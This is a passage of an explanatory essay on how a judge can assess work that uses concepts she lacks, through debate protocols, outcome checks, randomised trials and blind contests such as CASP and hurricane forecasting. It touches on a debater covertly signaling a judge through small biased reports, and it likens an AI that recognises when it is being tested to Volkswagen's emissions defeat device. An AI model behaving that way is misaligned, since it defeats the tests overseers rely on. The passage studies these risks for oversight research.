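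A debate like the one about primes follows only one branch of the argument, so it might still work if Bob knows which part of each explanation to dispute. Alice would explain the last concept in terms of the one before, Bob would dispute one part of the explanation, and after 40 rounds they would reach terms that the judge understands.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Suppose a fast test shows that a 600-digit number N is not prime, but neither debater can find its factors. Alice claims that N is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none between X and the square root of N. Bob knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but he would have to find a factor to say which. If he guesses, Alice can split the claim he picks in the same way, and he is soon likely to be attacking a true claim.

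Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. They did not expect this particular example to fool a judge, because Bob could explain why his test for primes is much easier to trust than Alice's argument. But the same problem arose when people debated physics questions. Debaters defending a wrong answer could often build a long argument with a fatal error that equally expert opponents could not find. Honest arguments could look much the same, with many steps that were each probably right, so the judge had no obvious way to tell the two kinds apart.

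Barnes and Christiano connected this with the concepts experts use. An expert can often make a short argument using concepts that a layperson lacks. She may trust those concepts because they have worked in many cases, not because she can derive them from simpler principles. Her confidence may be justified even though she has no argument that a layperson could check step by step. Debate therefore seems better suited to concepts that abbreviate a long chain of reasoning than to concepts learned from experience.

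Prover–estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, deals with part of the problem by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*). Alice still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob only estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice must then pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. In the example of N, Bob could assign a probability of 50% to each of Alice's two claims. Unless Alice knows something about where the factors are, she cannot show that either estimate is wrong, so she fails to establish that N is prime.

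Bob could use the same tactic against an honest argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts. The protocol's guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore holds only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts would not greatly change the probability of its conclusion. Stability is hard to define correctly, and the July 2026 version of the paper fixes an error in the original definition that had undermined the main theorem.

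A long chain of necessary steps is not stable. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 37%. A kernel can accept a formal proof of this length because it checks every step exactly, but human judgements are rarely so reliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it natural to distrust a delicate argument that rests on imprecise judgements. That seems reasonable for safety, but the protocol will reject some good work, because an honest producer has to find a more stable argument and there may not be one.

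*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose the judge would accept a claim if most published papers were correct and supported it, and Alice lists two thirds of all published papers as doing so. If the claim is false, at most half of all papers do, so Alice is wrong about at least a sixth of all papers, which is a quarter of her list. Bob can pick a paper from the list at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding a false entry.

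If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one false entry would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him win by showing that her argument is this sensitive to a single error.

Suppose each paper's correctness also depends on 99 others, and so on for five levels. Checking everything would involve about 9.5 billion items. Bob's chance of following a false claim all the way down is at least 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024, so at least one of 5,000 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. An honest debater does not need to guess the opponent's strategy, because following the protocol works against any strategy. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better.

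In all of these protocols, the judge has to accept how Alice breaks up her claim. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees at the start on a simple rule for combining the answers, and that people can easily verify when it applies. When work rests on a new concept, the judge may be unable to tell whether the rule applies. Yudkowsky's 11th-century observers could not confirm that the parts in the drawing would together cool a room. Alice could break that claim down until she reached a fact about how gases behave, but the observers would then have to test that fact or take her word for it.

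### What the judge takes from a debate

The theorems also assume that a judge's answers do not depend on how the debaters speak. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories whose culprits were known. Two language models wrote each debate, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then had one side rewritten to use more jargon, more words, a strong early framing of the case or fallacious reasoning. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect.

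The rewriting moved verdicts toward the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The researchers had kept only debates in which the rewriting swayed at least one AI judge, so an average debate might show a smaller effect. However, "thief" is a concept everyone already understands, and a judge who is new to a subject would presumably find it even harder to tell a necessary technical term from one meant to impress her.

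A judge can also reach the right verdict and still be steered in some other way. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can win honestly with evidence that also suggests that neglected maintenance caused the damage, a claim nobody asked her to prove.

Holland and colleagues study a mathematical version of this, in which Alice reports a probability at each step of a doubly-efficient debate. She can shift every report slightly, up or down, to signal something about a second question. Each shift is too small for Bob to challenge, but the signal becomes clear over many steps. They show that Bob can limit this signaling if he may also challenge the average error of recent reports. Averaging 100 reports lets him catch a bias about a tenth as large as he could catch in a single report.

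This result shows that a guarantee about the verdict does not extend to everything else the judge might learn. This is a problem for anyone who hopes debate will teach judges new concepts, because a debater who wins honestly can still choose which true things the judges hear. The result does not show that judges would come to believe something false, because it concerns how much information the debate reveals, and no people took part.

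### Checking what a system has learned

AI systems often learn rules from data without being able to justify them step by step, so it would be useful to check a rule without such a justification. Suppose a producer trains a system to predict which borrowers will default. The judge can estimate its error rate to within about five percentage points by testing it on about 400 randomly chosen loans whose outcomes she knows. She does not have to understand the rule the system learned, and she needs no more loans to test a complicated rule than a simple one.

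It is harder to tell whether the rule is close to the best one available. If it is wrong 10% of the time, another rule of the same type might be wrong only 2%. The obvious way to find out is to repeat the learning. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) credits Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff with formalising the question of whether a prover can spare the judge this work. They showed that for some families of rules, a judge who questions an untrusted prover needs much less data than someone who learns the rule from scratch.

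For other families, she needs almost as much data. *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (2024) gives one reason. A good rule may let the judge answer a simpler question, such as whether the data contain any pattern. If answering that question requires a lot of data, a prover often cannot reduce the amount she needs by much.

The producer's rule may use concepts the judge has never heard of, since she only has to compare its predictions with the right answers. But she needs to have those answers. For loans, she can wait and see who defaults. If the system were predicting which contracts a lawyer would approve, she would still have to ask the lawyer.

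## When is it enough that the thing works?

Yudkowsky's 11th-century observers could judge the air conditioner once someone switched it on. But this case is easy to judge by outcome, because the result is quick, harmless and obviously due to the machine.

### Detectors that exist only in simulation

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as collisions between black holes. The American observatory LIGO detects them by sending laser light up and down two four-kilometre arms and measuring changes in length smaller than the width of a proton. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a search program called Urania to look for better detector layouts. Urania starts with a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters, which divide a beam in two, and adjusts up to several hundred settings. A mirror set to let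 all the light through has the same effect as no mirror, so the program can change the layout by changing only the settings.

After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, Urania found 50 layouts that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the current detectors. Krenn and colleagues had first tuned Voyager for each kind of signal, so better settings alone could not explain the gains. For the signals that follow a merger of two neutron stars, the layouts were on average 4.1 times as sensitive. Such a detector can pick up the same source from 4.1 times as far away, so it covers about 69 times the volume of space.

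The layouts were hard to understand. Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine (*AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*) that he would have called one of them ridiculous if a student had proposed it. The team needed months to work out that an extra three-kilometre ring for the light probably reduced noise by a principle that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried. But the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light reported in *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* that many of Urania's tricks were still "completely alien" to the researchers.

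All these gains come from simulation. *Generative Optical Design*, Caltech Experimental Gravity's own page about the project, states that nobody has built any of the layouts. Like Lean's kernel, the simulator applies the same rules to everything it checks, however strange, so a judge who trusts it doesn't need to know why a layout works. Unlike the kernel, it can be wrong about the world, because it includes only the effects somebody put into it.

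Krenn and colleagues describe two problems of this kind. When they calculated the sensitivity at too few frequencies, the program produced layouts with very narrow resonances at those frequencies. Such a detector would perform excellently in the test but be useless for most real signals. They fixed this by testing 100 frequencies. Later, they simplified three of the best layouts and found that thermal noise in the mirror coatings was unacceptably high in the ones with very short cavities. They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the layouts again. They could fix both problems without fully understanding the layouts, but they had to know what a resonance is and that warm mirrors produce noise.

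PyTheus, another of Krenn's programs, has passed a harder test. Krenn's student Sören Arlt used it to look for a better way of doing entanglement swapping, which links the quantum states of two particles of light that have never interacted. Anton Zeilinger and colleagues had proposed a method in 1993. PyTheus produced a simpler arrangement that neither Arlt nor Krenn recognised. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn told Quanta Magazine. A separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work, and in December 2024 Xiao-Song Ma's team in China reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked.

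### Chips that people can measure

Wireless chips use patterns of metal to carry signals into and out of their transistors. At very high frequencies, the shape of the metal determines how the metal behaves, and engineers usually choose from a small set of shapes they understand. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton instead uses programs that search through nearly arbitrary patterns. Many of these patterns consist of small square tiles, each either metal or blank, and resemble QR codes.

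In *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), Karahan, Liu and Sengupta designed one such pattern for the output of an amplifier. A neural network predicted how each candidate would behave, so the search didn't need a slow simulation at every step. The amplifier could deliver between about 47 and 89 milliwatts at frequencies from 30 to 94 gigahertz, and it turned 16% to 24.7% of the power supplied to it into added signal power. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025), from the same group, extends the approach to the choice of circuit and reports measurements from silicon chips designed this way.

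An engineer can connect such an amplifier to a power meter and see whether it meets the specification at every frequency she cares about. She does not need to know why any tile is where it is, so premise 2 is false for this sort of work.

She might still want to know how the design works if something goes wrong. Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, point out that engineers have no established way to find the fault if a pattern misses its specification or behaves differently once it is built. They asked the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to diagnose and repair seven failing patterns. It could change at most 12 of the 324 tiles in each, and had five rounds of simulation to check its edits. All seven improved, and five met the specification. In one, the model noticed a metal plate connected only to ground. It changed two tiles to join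 the plate to the signal path instead, which reduced the loss from 0.80 to 0.46 decibels, compared with the 0.42 it had predicted.

This repair looks like the result of understanding the pattern. However, Zhou and Sengupta did not try random edits with the same number of simulations, so it is hard to tell how much the diagnoses helped overall. They also did not build any of the repaired patterns.

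Understanding also helps people reuse an idea. Krenn told Scientific American that once his team understood a solution from an earlier program, MELVIN, they could generalise it immediately. If they had checked only the outcome, they would have learned just that this one solution worked.

### Ether and hand-washing

On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital while a surgeon cut a tumour from the man's neck. Surgeons in London were using ether before the end of the year, though nobody could say how it worked. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton found that the anaesthetics that dissolve best in oil are also the strongest, which suggested that they act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics can act directly on a protein with no fat present. Most researchers now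 think that proteins are the main targets, but they still can't fully explain how anaesthetics remove consciousness.

Surgeons didn't need to understand ether's mechanism to judge whether it worked. They knew how patients behaved during surgery without it, so a patient who lay still and later remembered no pain was convincing evidence. The effect came within minutes and wore off within hours.

They were slower to learn about the risks. In January 1848 Hannah Greener, who was 15, died within minutes of inhaling chloroform to have a toenail removed. If an anaesthetic kills one patient in 3,000, a surgeon who has used it on 300 patients has about a 90% chance of never having seen a death, and might sincerely report that it is safe.

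Hand-washing was received very differently. The Vienna Maternity Hospital had two clinics, one for teaching doctors and medical students and the other for midwives. According to the James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis studies of death in childbirth*, the hospital admitted women to the two clinics on alternate days, without selecting cases for either. From 1840 to 1846, 98.4 mothers died for every 1,000 births in the doctors' clinic and 36.2 in the midwives' clinic. Almost all of them died of childbed fever.

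Ignaz Semmelweis, who joined the hospital in 1846, concluded that doctors and students were carrying something from the corpses they dissected to the women they examined. In May 1847 he had them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. ScienceAlert gives the usual summary, that mortality fell from around 18% in April to less than 2% by July. This comparison overstates the effect of the hand-washing, because April was an exceptionally bad month and the rate had also been just under 2% in February, before the washing began. The figures for all of 1848 are more persuasive. By Semmelweis's count, 45 of 3,556 mothers died in the doctors' clinic and 43 of 3,219 in the midwives' clinic, or about 1.3% in each.

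Senior staff were not persuaded and credited the hospital's new ventilation instead, according to I, Science. This made sense to people who believed that bad air caused disease. Vienna was still installing expensive air ducts in the maternity clinic in 1864, according to The New York Review of Books. Semmelweis made his discovery before Louis Pasteur's work on germs, and the James Lind Library's *How dramatic were the effects of handwashing on maternal mortality* notes that no strong explanation for it was available at the time.

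Doctors resisted hand-washing for more than one reason. Semmelweis proposed a mechanism, but it conflicted with the accepted theory and implied that doctors had been killing their patients. He also published no full account until 1861. Ether had no accepted explanation either, but anyone in the operating theatre could see it work, and I think that difference mattered more. Nine out of ten mothers survived even in the doctors' clinic, so no single birth could show that hand-washing had saved someone. The evidence was a difference between two rates, which could have had many causes.

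### What a randomised trial can do without a theory

A randomised trial would have dealt with most of those causes. Suppose the staff of the doctors' clinic had tossed a coin for each woman and washed their hands before examining her only if it came up heads. Let Y₁ be 1 if she would die when examined with washed hands and 0 if she would live, and let Y₀ be the same for unwashed hands. Nobody can observe both for the same woman. But the coin has no connection with her health, so the women who got heads are a random sample of all the women, and so are those who got tails. Therefore

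average death rate after heads − average death rate after tails ≈ average of (Y₁ − Y₀),

which is the average effect of the washing. The two sides differ only by chance, and the difference shrinks as the trial grows. If 36 of 1,000 women died after heads and 98 of 1,000 after tails, the gap would be 6.2 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than once in a million trials.

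This reasoning uses no theory of childbed fever. It works even for causes nobody has thought of, because the coin toss spreads them evenly between the groups, apart from chance differences. The new ventilation would have reached both groups equally, so it could not have explained a difference between them.

But the trial has to vary the right thing. Admitting women to the two clinics on alternate days was already quite close to a randomised trial. It showed that something about the doctors' clinic was killing women, but not what, because the clinics differed in staff, rooms and routines as well as in what was on people's hands. Semmelweis needed an idea about the cause to know what to change. A judge of somebody else's work has an easier task, because the producer has already told her which treatment to test.

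### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

Evidence-based medicine, the movement to base treatment on explicitly graded evidence, normally ranks statistical trials above evidence about mechanisms. Clarke, Gillies and colleagues argue in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (2013) that the two are complementary and that neither should rank below the other. They build on a thesis that Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007. That thesis, as Williamson states it in *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (2019), is that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires establishing both that the cause and effect are appropriately correlated and that "some underlying mechanism" can account for the correlation.

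If this meant that the judge had to know the mechanism, premise 2 would be roughly true of medicine. But someone can have good reason to think that a mechanism exists without knowing what it is. Everyone who watched Morton's patient could be confident that ether was affecting the man's nerves or brain. A large, well-run trial also provides such a reason, because it makes chance and bias unlikely explanations of the result. Read this way, the thesis lets a judge accept a treatment whose mechanism she has no concept of. Wilde (2022) objects in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis* that a strong version of the thesis has to deny a plausible counterexample, while defenders of a weaker version must give up their preferred account of what causal claims explain. Anaesthesia seems to me to count heavily against any version that requires the judge to know the details of the mechanism.

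A plausible mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors often gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with many irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the beats. But in a large American trial of two of them, encainide and flecainide, 63 of the 755 patients who took a drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. A judge who relied on the mechanism would have approved a treatment that more than doubled the death rate.

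Knowledge of a mechanism is probably most useful for extending a trial's results. A trial measures the average effect on the patients who took part. Someone who knows how a drug works can often say whether it will also work in children or alongside another drug. Without that knowledge, they would have to run another trial or take the risk.

### Six conditions

Someone who relies on an outcome check reasons that because a thing did well when people tried it, it will do well when they depend on it. For this to be safe without any understanding of how the thing works, six conditions have to hold:

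1. The judge can state the goal in terms she already has.
2. The result shows soon enough to affect her decision.
3. She can survive a failure.
4. She can trace the effect to the work.
5. The tests resemble later use.
6. Serious harms would show up in what she measures.

The Princeton amplifier meets all these conditions fairly well. Its goal is a list of numbers, a measurement takes minutes, a failed chip costs some money, and the engineer can test the amplifier in the device that will use it. Krenn and colleagues list similar but fewer requirements for machine design: a huge space of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective. A good simulator gives quick results and makes failure harmless, and the requirement that it be reliable has to cover most of the other conditions.

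Observers have trouble judging whether something works when its goal involves a concept they don't have. If Yudkowsky's observers were given a working Geiger counter, which clicks when radiation hits it, they would hear it click faster near some rocks than others but have no idea whether it should. They could still ask a question in their own terms, such as whether people who avoid those rocks live longer, but they would have to wait decades for the answer.

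Even when the goal is familiar, the result often takes a long time to appear. Suppose an AI system proposes a drug that people should take at 30 to prevent dementia at 80. A judge can't wait fifty years to decide, so she would look for something that changes sooner, such as the level of a protein in the blood. She then needs a reason to believe that changing the protein prevents dementia. That is a claim about how the drug works, so judging it again requires understanding. The heart drugs show how badly this can go, since they passed the quick test but failed on the outcome it was meant to predict.

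Some plans can't be tested before they are carried out. Before the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether it might start a runaway reaction in the nitrogen of the atmosphere. They could not safely test this, so they relied on a calculation that the hot gas would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it. A judge without the concepts of nuclear physics would have had to trust the physicists. She could sometimes ask for a smaller trial first, but that helps only if the danger doesn't depend on scale.

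It is hard to tell whether the work caused an effect when there is only one case. If a central bank follows an AI system's advice and inflation falls, it might have fallen anyway, and the bank cannot run a randomised trial on many identical economies to find out. A judge could compare the country with its neighbours, as people compared the two clinics in Vienna, but she would need to know enough economics to choose suitable ones.

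Tests can differ from later use by accident, as they did when Urania's resonances fell exactly on the tested frequencies, or because the producer arranged it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that millions of its diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced the pollution during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI system that could tell when people were testing it could do something similar. The researchers who exposed the discrepancy in Volkswagen's emissions had not read the software. They put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A judge can therefore sometimes defeat a trick she doesn't understand by testing in conditions the producer did not expect.

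Harms are the hardest to test for, because the judge has to measure something that would reveal them. Starting in the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women a synthetic hormone, diethylstilbestrol, to prevent miscarriages. A 1953 trial in Chicago found that it did not prevent them, but many doctors kept prescribing it. In 1971 doctors in Boston linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, then in their teens or early twenties. A trial that followed the mothers until they gave birth could show that the drug didn't work, but enrolling more mothers would not have revealed the cancers, because someone would have had to think of following the daughters for twenty years.

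## What do blind prediction contests establish?

In a blind prediction contest, entrants submit their answers before they can learn the right ones, and a judge then compares the two. The judge doesn't need to know how the entrants reached their answers, so a good result might give her reason to trust a system that uses concepts she lacks.

### The shapes of proteins

The best-known blind prediction contest is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, held every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the order of the amino acids is quick, but measuring the shape can take months or years. Entrants get the order and have to predict the shape.

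The organisers ask laboratories which structures they expect to finish soon and have not made public. They release the sequences, collect the entrants' models by a deadline and wait for the measured structures. Independent assessors then compare the two. CASP (2026) does not let assessors compete in the parts of the contest they assess, and they normally see entrants' group numbers instead of names. This makes it hard for an assessor to favour a friend or mark down a method she considers absurd.

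The main score for a single protein, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one as closely as it can and counts the amino acids that end up near their true positions. If P₁ is the percentage within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), P₂ the percentage within two, and so on, then

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

If 60% of the amino acids are within one ångström, 80% within two, 90% within four and 98% within eight, the score is the average of these percentages, 82. Calculating it requires only distance measurements, not a theory of how proteins fold.

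In the early rounds, assessors mostly asked whether prediction was useful at all. In 2020 Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, a neural network that had learned from published structures. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models that year had a median score above 90 and that many were about as accurate as an experiment. The assessors could establish the models' accuracy without understanding the network, so premise 2 is false for this kind of work.

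Predictions for complexes, in which several proteins fit together, made a similar leap in 2022. The 2024 round brought almost no further gain on single proteins, probably because the models already agreed with the experiments about as well as the experiments' own accuracy allows. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the problem of predicting the fold of a single protein domain "nearly solved". But *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the complexes were highly challenging, especially antibodies attached to their targets, and that each group got only about a quarter of these right. Predictions for RNA molecules were poor unless a related structure was already available.

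The 2026 round, for which CASP lists 269 registered groups, concentrated on these weak areas. 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported for the Xinhua news agency, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places at the conference in Rome, including those for single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's program runs several prediction engines side by side and selects among their results. Xinhua gives only rankings, so the best entry on antibody complexes could still be wrong about most of them.

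A score based on agreement with experiment also can't show that a model is more accurate than the measurement, because any difference between them counts against the model. In 2024, one assessor checked how well the computed and measured structures each fitted the underlying electron-microscope maps, and could suggest improvements to three of the measured structures. So a judge can sometimes find out that a system's answer is better than the reference answer by checking both against the original data.

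### Why the predictions have to come first

A thousand people who have seen the results of ten coin tosses can each devise a theory that fits those results. If they had written down their guesses beforehand, each person would have had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right.

Even honest scientists can fit a theory to known answers. A researcher who knows the right shape of a protein may keep adjusting her program while the result looks wrong and stop when it looks right. A neural network with millions of adjustable numbers can memorise the examples it learned from. In both cases, the fit is weak evidence that the method will predict the next protein correctly.

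Sealing the predictions does not rule out luck. If all thousand people guess, there is about a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten tosses right. A judge who hears only from the winner should ask for ten more predictions. Luck could not plausibly produce accurate positions for hundreds of amino acids in dozens of proteins, but it may determine which of several equally good groups finishes first.

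The answers also have to stay secret. AlphaFold 2 did so well in 2020 that some people wondered whether DeepMind had cheated. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, had spent about ten years trying to solve the structure of a protein from a single-celled organism. His team had X-ray data but could not interpret it. With AlphaFold's model as a guide, they interpreted it in half an hour. DeepMind could not have obtained the structure from someone else, because nobody had solved it.

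### Hurricanes

Nobody can leak next week's weather either. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position and strength of each storm every six hours, up to five days ahead. After the season it compares these forecasts with its best reconstruction of what the storm did. The center also compares them with a simple baseline that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the current atmosphere:

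skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that official forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025 missed the storm's position by an average of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at five days. The 12-hour error was 52% smaller than the baseline's, so the baseline missed by about 42 nautical miles. Without this comparison, a judge might mistake a season of easily predicted storms for good forecasting.

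Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from weather records going back to 1940 and from the tracks and strengths of past storms. Unlike conventional models, it does not solve the equations of physics. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns "in very subtle ways that a person could not extract on their own". If so, the center's forecasters may lack the model's concepts, but they can still measure the errors in its forecasts.

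The model was slightly better than the official Atlantic forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead in 2025, and it did better still in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that through 6 September, its track forecasts beat the official ones by up to 30% at five days ahead across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The Atlantic had no hurricane until 7 October, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026), so all the hurricanes in that comparison were in the Pacific.

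The model also did well when an Atlantic hurricane finally came. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, three days ahead, the model predicted the time of Hurricane Isaias's landfall in Florida to within a few hours, while the main physics-based systems put it a day or more too late. This was one storm, but the result agrees with the record from the rest of the season.

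Success on one measure may not extend to another. In 2025 the European forecasting centre's AI model predicted storm tracks better than its physics-based model did, but showed essentially no skill at predicting storm strength. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) attributes much of this failure to coarse training data, which led the model to weaken hurricanes too quickly. In August 2026 the developers introduced a correction that reduced the error on strength by a factor of three when they tried it on the 2025 season. They already knew what the 2025 storms had done, so testing whether the correction works requires new storms.

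Average error also leaves out some of what people need from a forecast. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, were the most accurate overall, but at first they jumped around far more than the official ones. The National Hurricane Center deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials have to decide whether to evacuate people. A judge therefore has to know what people use the forecasts for, but not how the model makes them.

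### Which result is real?

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, introduced a contest called BrainBench. Each of its 200 questions shows the original abstract of a neuroscience paper and a version in which somebody has changed the result, for example from a decrease to an increase, while keeping the abstract coherent. Guessing would pick the original 50% of the time. The 171 neuroscientists who took part picked it 63.4% of the time, and the language models averaged 81.4%. Even answers from people who rated themselves most expert on a question were right 66.2% of the time.

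The researchers calculated how predictable the wording of each version was for a model and counted the more predictable version as the model's choice. The models gave no reasons for their choices.

The papers were published in 2023, so the contest was blind only if the models had not already seen them. Luo and colleagues found no sign of memorisation. The models also did no better on papers from early in the year, which were more likely to have been in their training data. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (Luo, Ramscar and Love, 2024) provides a stronger safeguard by training small models from scratch on neuroscience papers published between 2002 and 2022. The largest of these models still beat the experts.

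They also trained models on the same papers with every character in reverse order. These models did about as well as the others, although no neuroscientist could learn the subject that way. Questions that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others (an average correlation of 0.69), but their difficulty for models was almost unrelated to their difficulty for people (0.09). An expert therefore couldn't use her own sense of difficulty to guess where a model would fail. She could do better by looking at how strongly the model preferred one version, since stronger preferences were more often right in the original study.

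BrainBench is easier than forecasting a result without being given options, because someone has already written the two possible answers, and they needed the concepts to do so. If a system used a new concept to predict something that no neuroscientist had thought of, that prediction would not be among the options.

### How much does a clean record show?

A judge may want to know how often a system will fail, as well as whether it beats its rivals. If the trials are independent and the system fails each with probability p, the chance that it passes n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 3%, the chance of passing 100 in a row is just under 5%. A judge who sees 100 passes and no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%.

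For larger numbers of trials, the limit is close to 3/n, so showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

Few contests are nearly this large. CASP had 101 targets in 2024, so a program that got all of them right could still have a failure rate of almost 3%. That rate may be acceptable to a chemist who will test the prediction in the laboratory anyway, but it is far too high for a system that controls something dangerous.

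The trials are often not independent, either. The National Hurricane Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but they covered only 13 named storms. A model that is wrong in one forecast for a storm will probably be wrong in many others for the same storm. If the judge counts storms instead of forecasts, a season without a bad error shows only that the model goes badly wrong on fewer than about one storm in five.

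All these limits apply only to cases like those in the trials. For the 2024 round of CASP, drug companies supplied unpublished structures of small molecules attached to proteins. AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, predicted the molecules' positions with a median error of just over one ångström. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider about one ångström a realistic requirement for a chemist choosing the next compound to make, so roughly half the predictions were good enough. But these proteins were well-known drug targets, and related structures were already public. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite another benchmark in which such programs performed dramatically worse on novel complexes.

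Someone looking for a new kind of drug cares most about these novel cases. Before she relies on the program's record, she has to decide whether her protein is similar enough to the ones in the contest, and knowing which similarities matter may require the concept she lacks. She can avoid the question by testing the program on a random sample of the cases she will face, but only if she can get the right answers for them.

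Entrants in CASP also had to predict how strongly each molecule binds to its protein. They did badly, putting only about 71% of pairs in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. The organisers then gave them the measured structures, which show exactly where each molecule sits, and let them try again, but the predictions did not improve.

### Good scores for impossible molecules

Contests for drug binding usually score a predicted position, or pose, by its root-mean-square deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance between each atom's predicted and true positions. Suppose a molecule has 25 atoms, and a program places 24 of them exactly and one five ångströms away. The deviation is √(25/25), or one ångström, which is an excellent score. But the bonds between such atoms are only about 1.5 ångströms long, so the program has predicted a molecule that cannot exist.

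*PoseBusters (2023)* found that this sort of failure was common. It compared five deep-learning programs with two older ones, using basic chemical checks, such as whether bonds had normal lengths, certain rings were flat, and the drug's atoms did not overlap the protein's. The deep-learning programs often failed these checks, and they also did worse on proteins unlike those they were trained on. When predictions had to pass the checks, none of the deep-learning programs beat the older ones. Deep learning has improved since then, and AlphaFold 3 clearly outperformed one of those older programs at CASP in 2024.

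A predicted pose can also be physically possible and correct for the wrong reason. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs on an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. They replaced the amino acids that hold ATP in place with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of their contacts with ATP. The programs still put ATP in much the same position. When they filled the pocket with a bulky amino acid instead, the programs still tended to put ATP in the old site, sometimes with overlapping atoms.

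This suggests that the programs relied partly on memorized examples of where ATP goes in enzymes of this kind. The evidence is not conclusive, because the programs had to put the ATP somewhere and nobody measured what the altered enzymes do. An ordinary contest could hardly have revealed this possibility, because natural enzymes with this pocket do bind ATP there. A program that reproduces a memorized answer would get the same score as one that calculates it from the forces between atoms.

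Organisers can add the missing checks, and they often do. When DeepMind introduced AlphaFold 3 in 2024, it tested the program on the PoseBusters benchmark and reported that 4.4% of the predictions got the handedness of a molecule wrong. CASP now asks entrants to estimate the accuracy of their own models for drugs and RNA as well as proteins. For protein complexes, it also withholds the number of copies of each chain in the first stage, because researchers often don't know that number.

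But somebody has to know which checks to add. Chemists knew about bond lengths long before anyone used a neural network to predict a pose, and Masters and his colleagues knew which amino acids to change. A judge who does not understand the field lacks this knowledge. She could let rivals choose the test cases, much as a debate relies on an opponent to expose a lie, but rivals can find failures only in what the contest measures. If nobody had thought to check bond lengths, no choice of proteins would have exposed the impossible molecules.

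### Does success make the explanation credible?

A system that keeps predicting correctly may also offer an explanation of how the world works. How far its correct predictions justify believing that explanation depends on whether the system needed it to make them.

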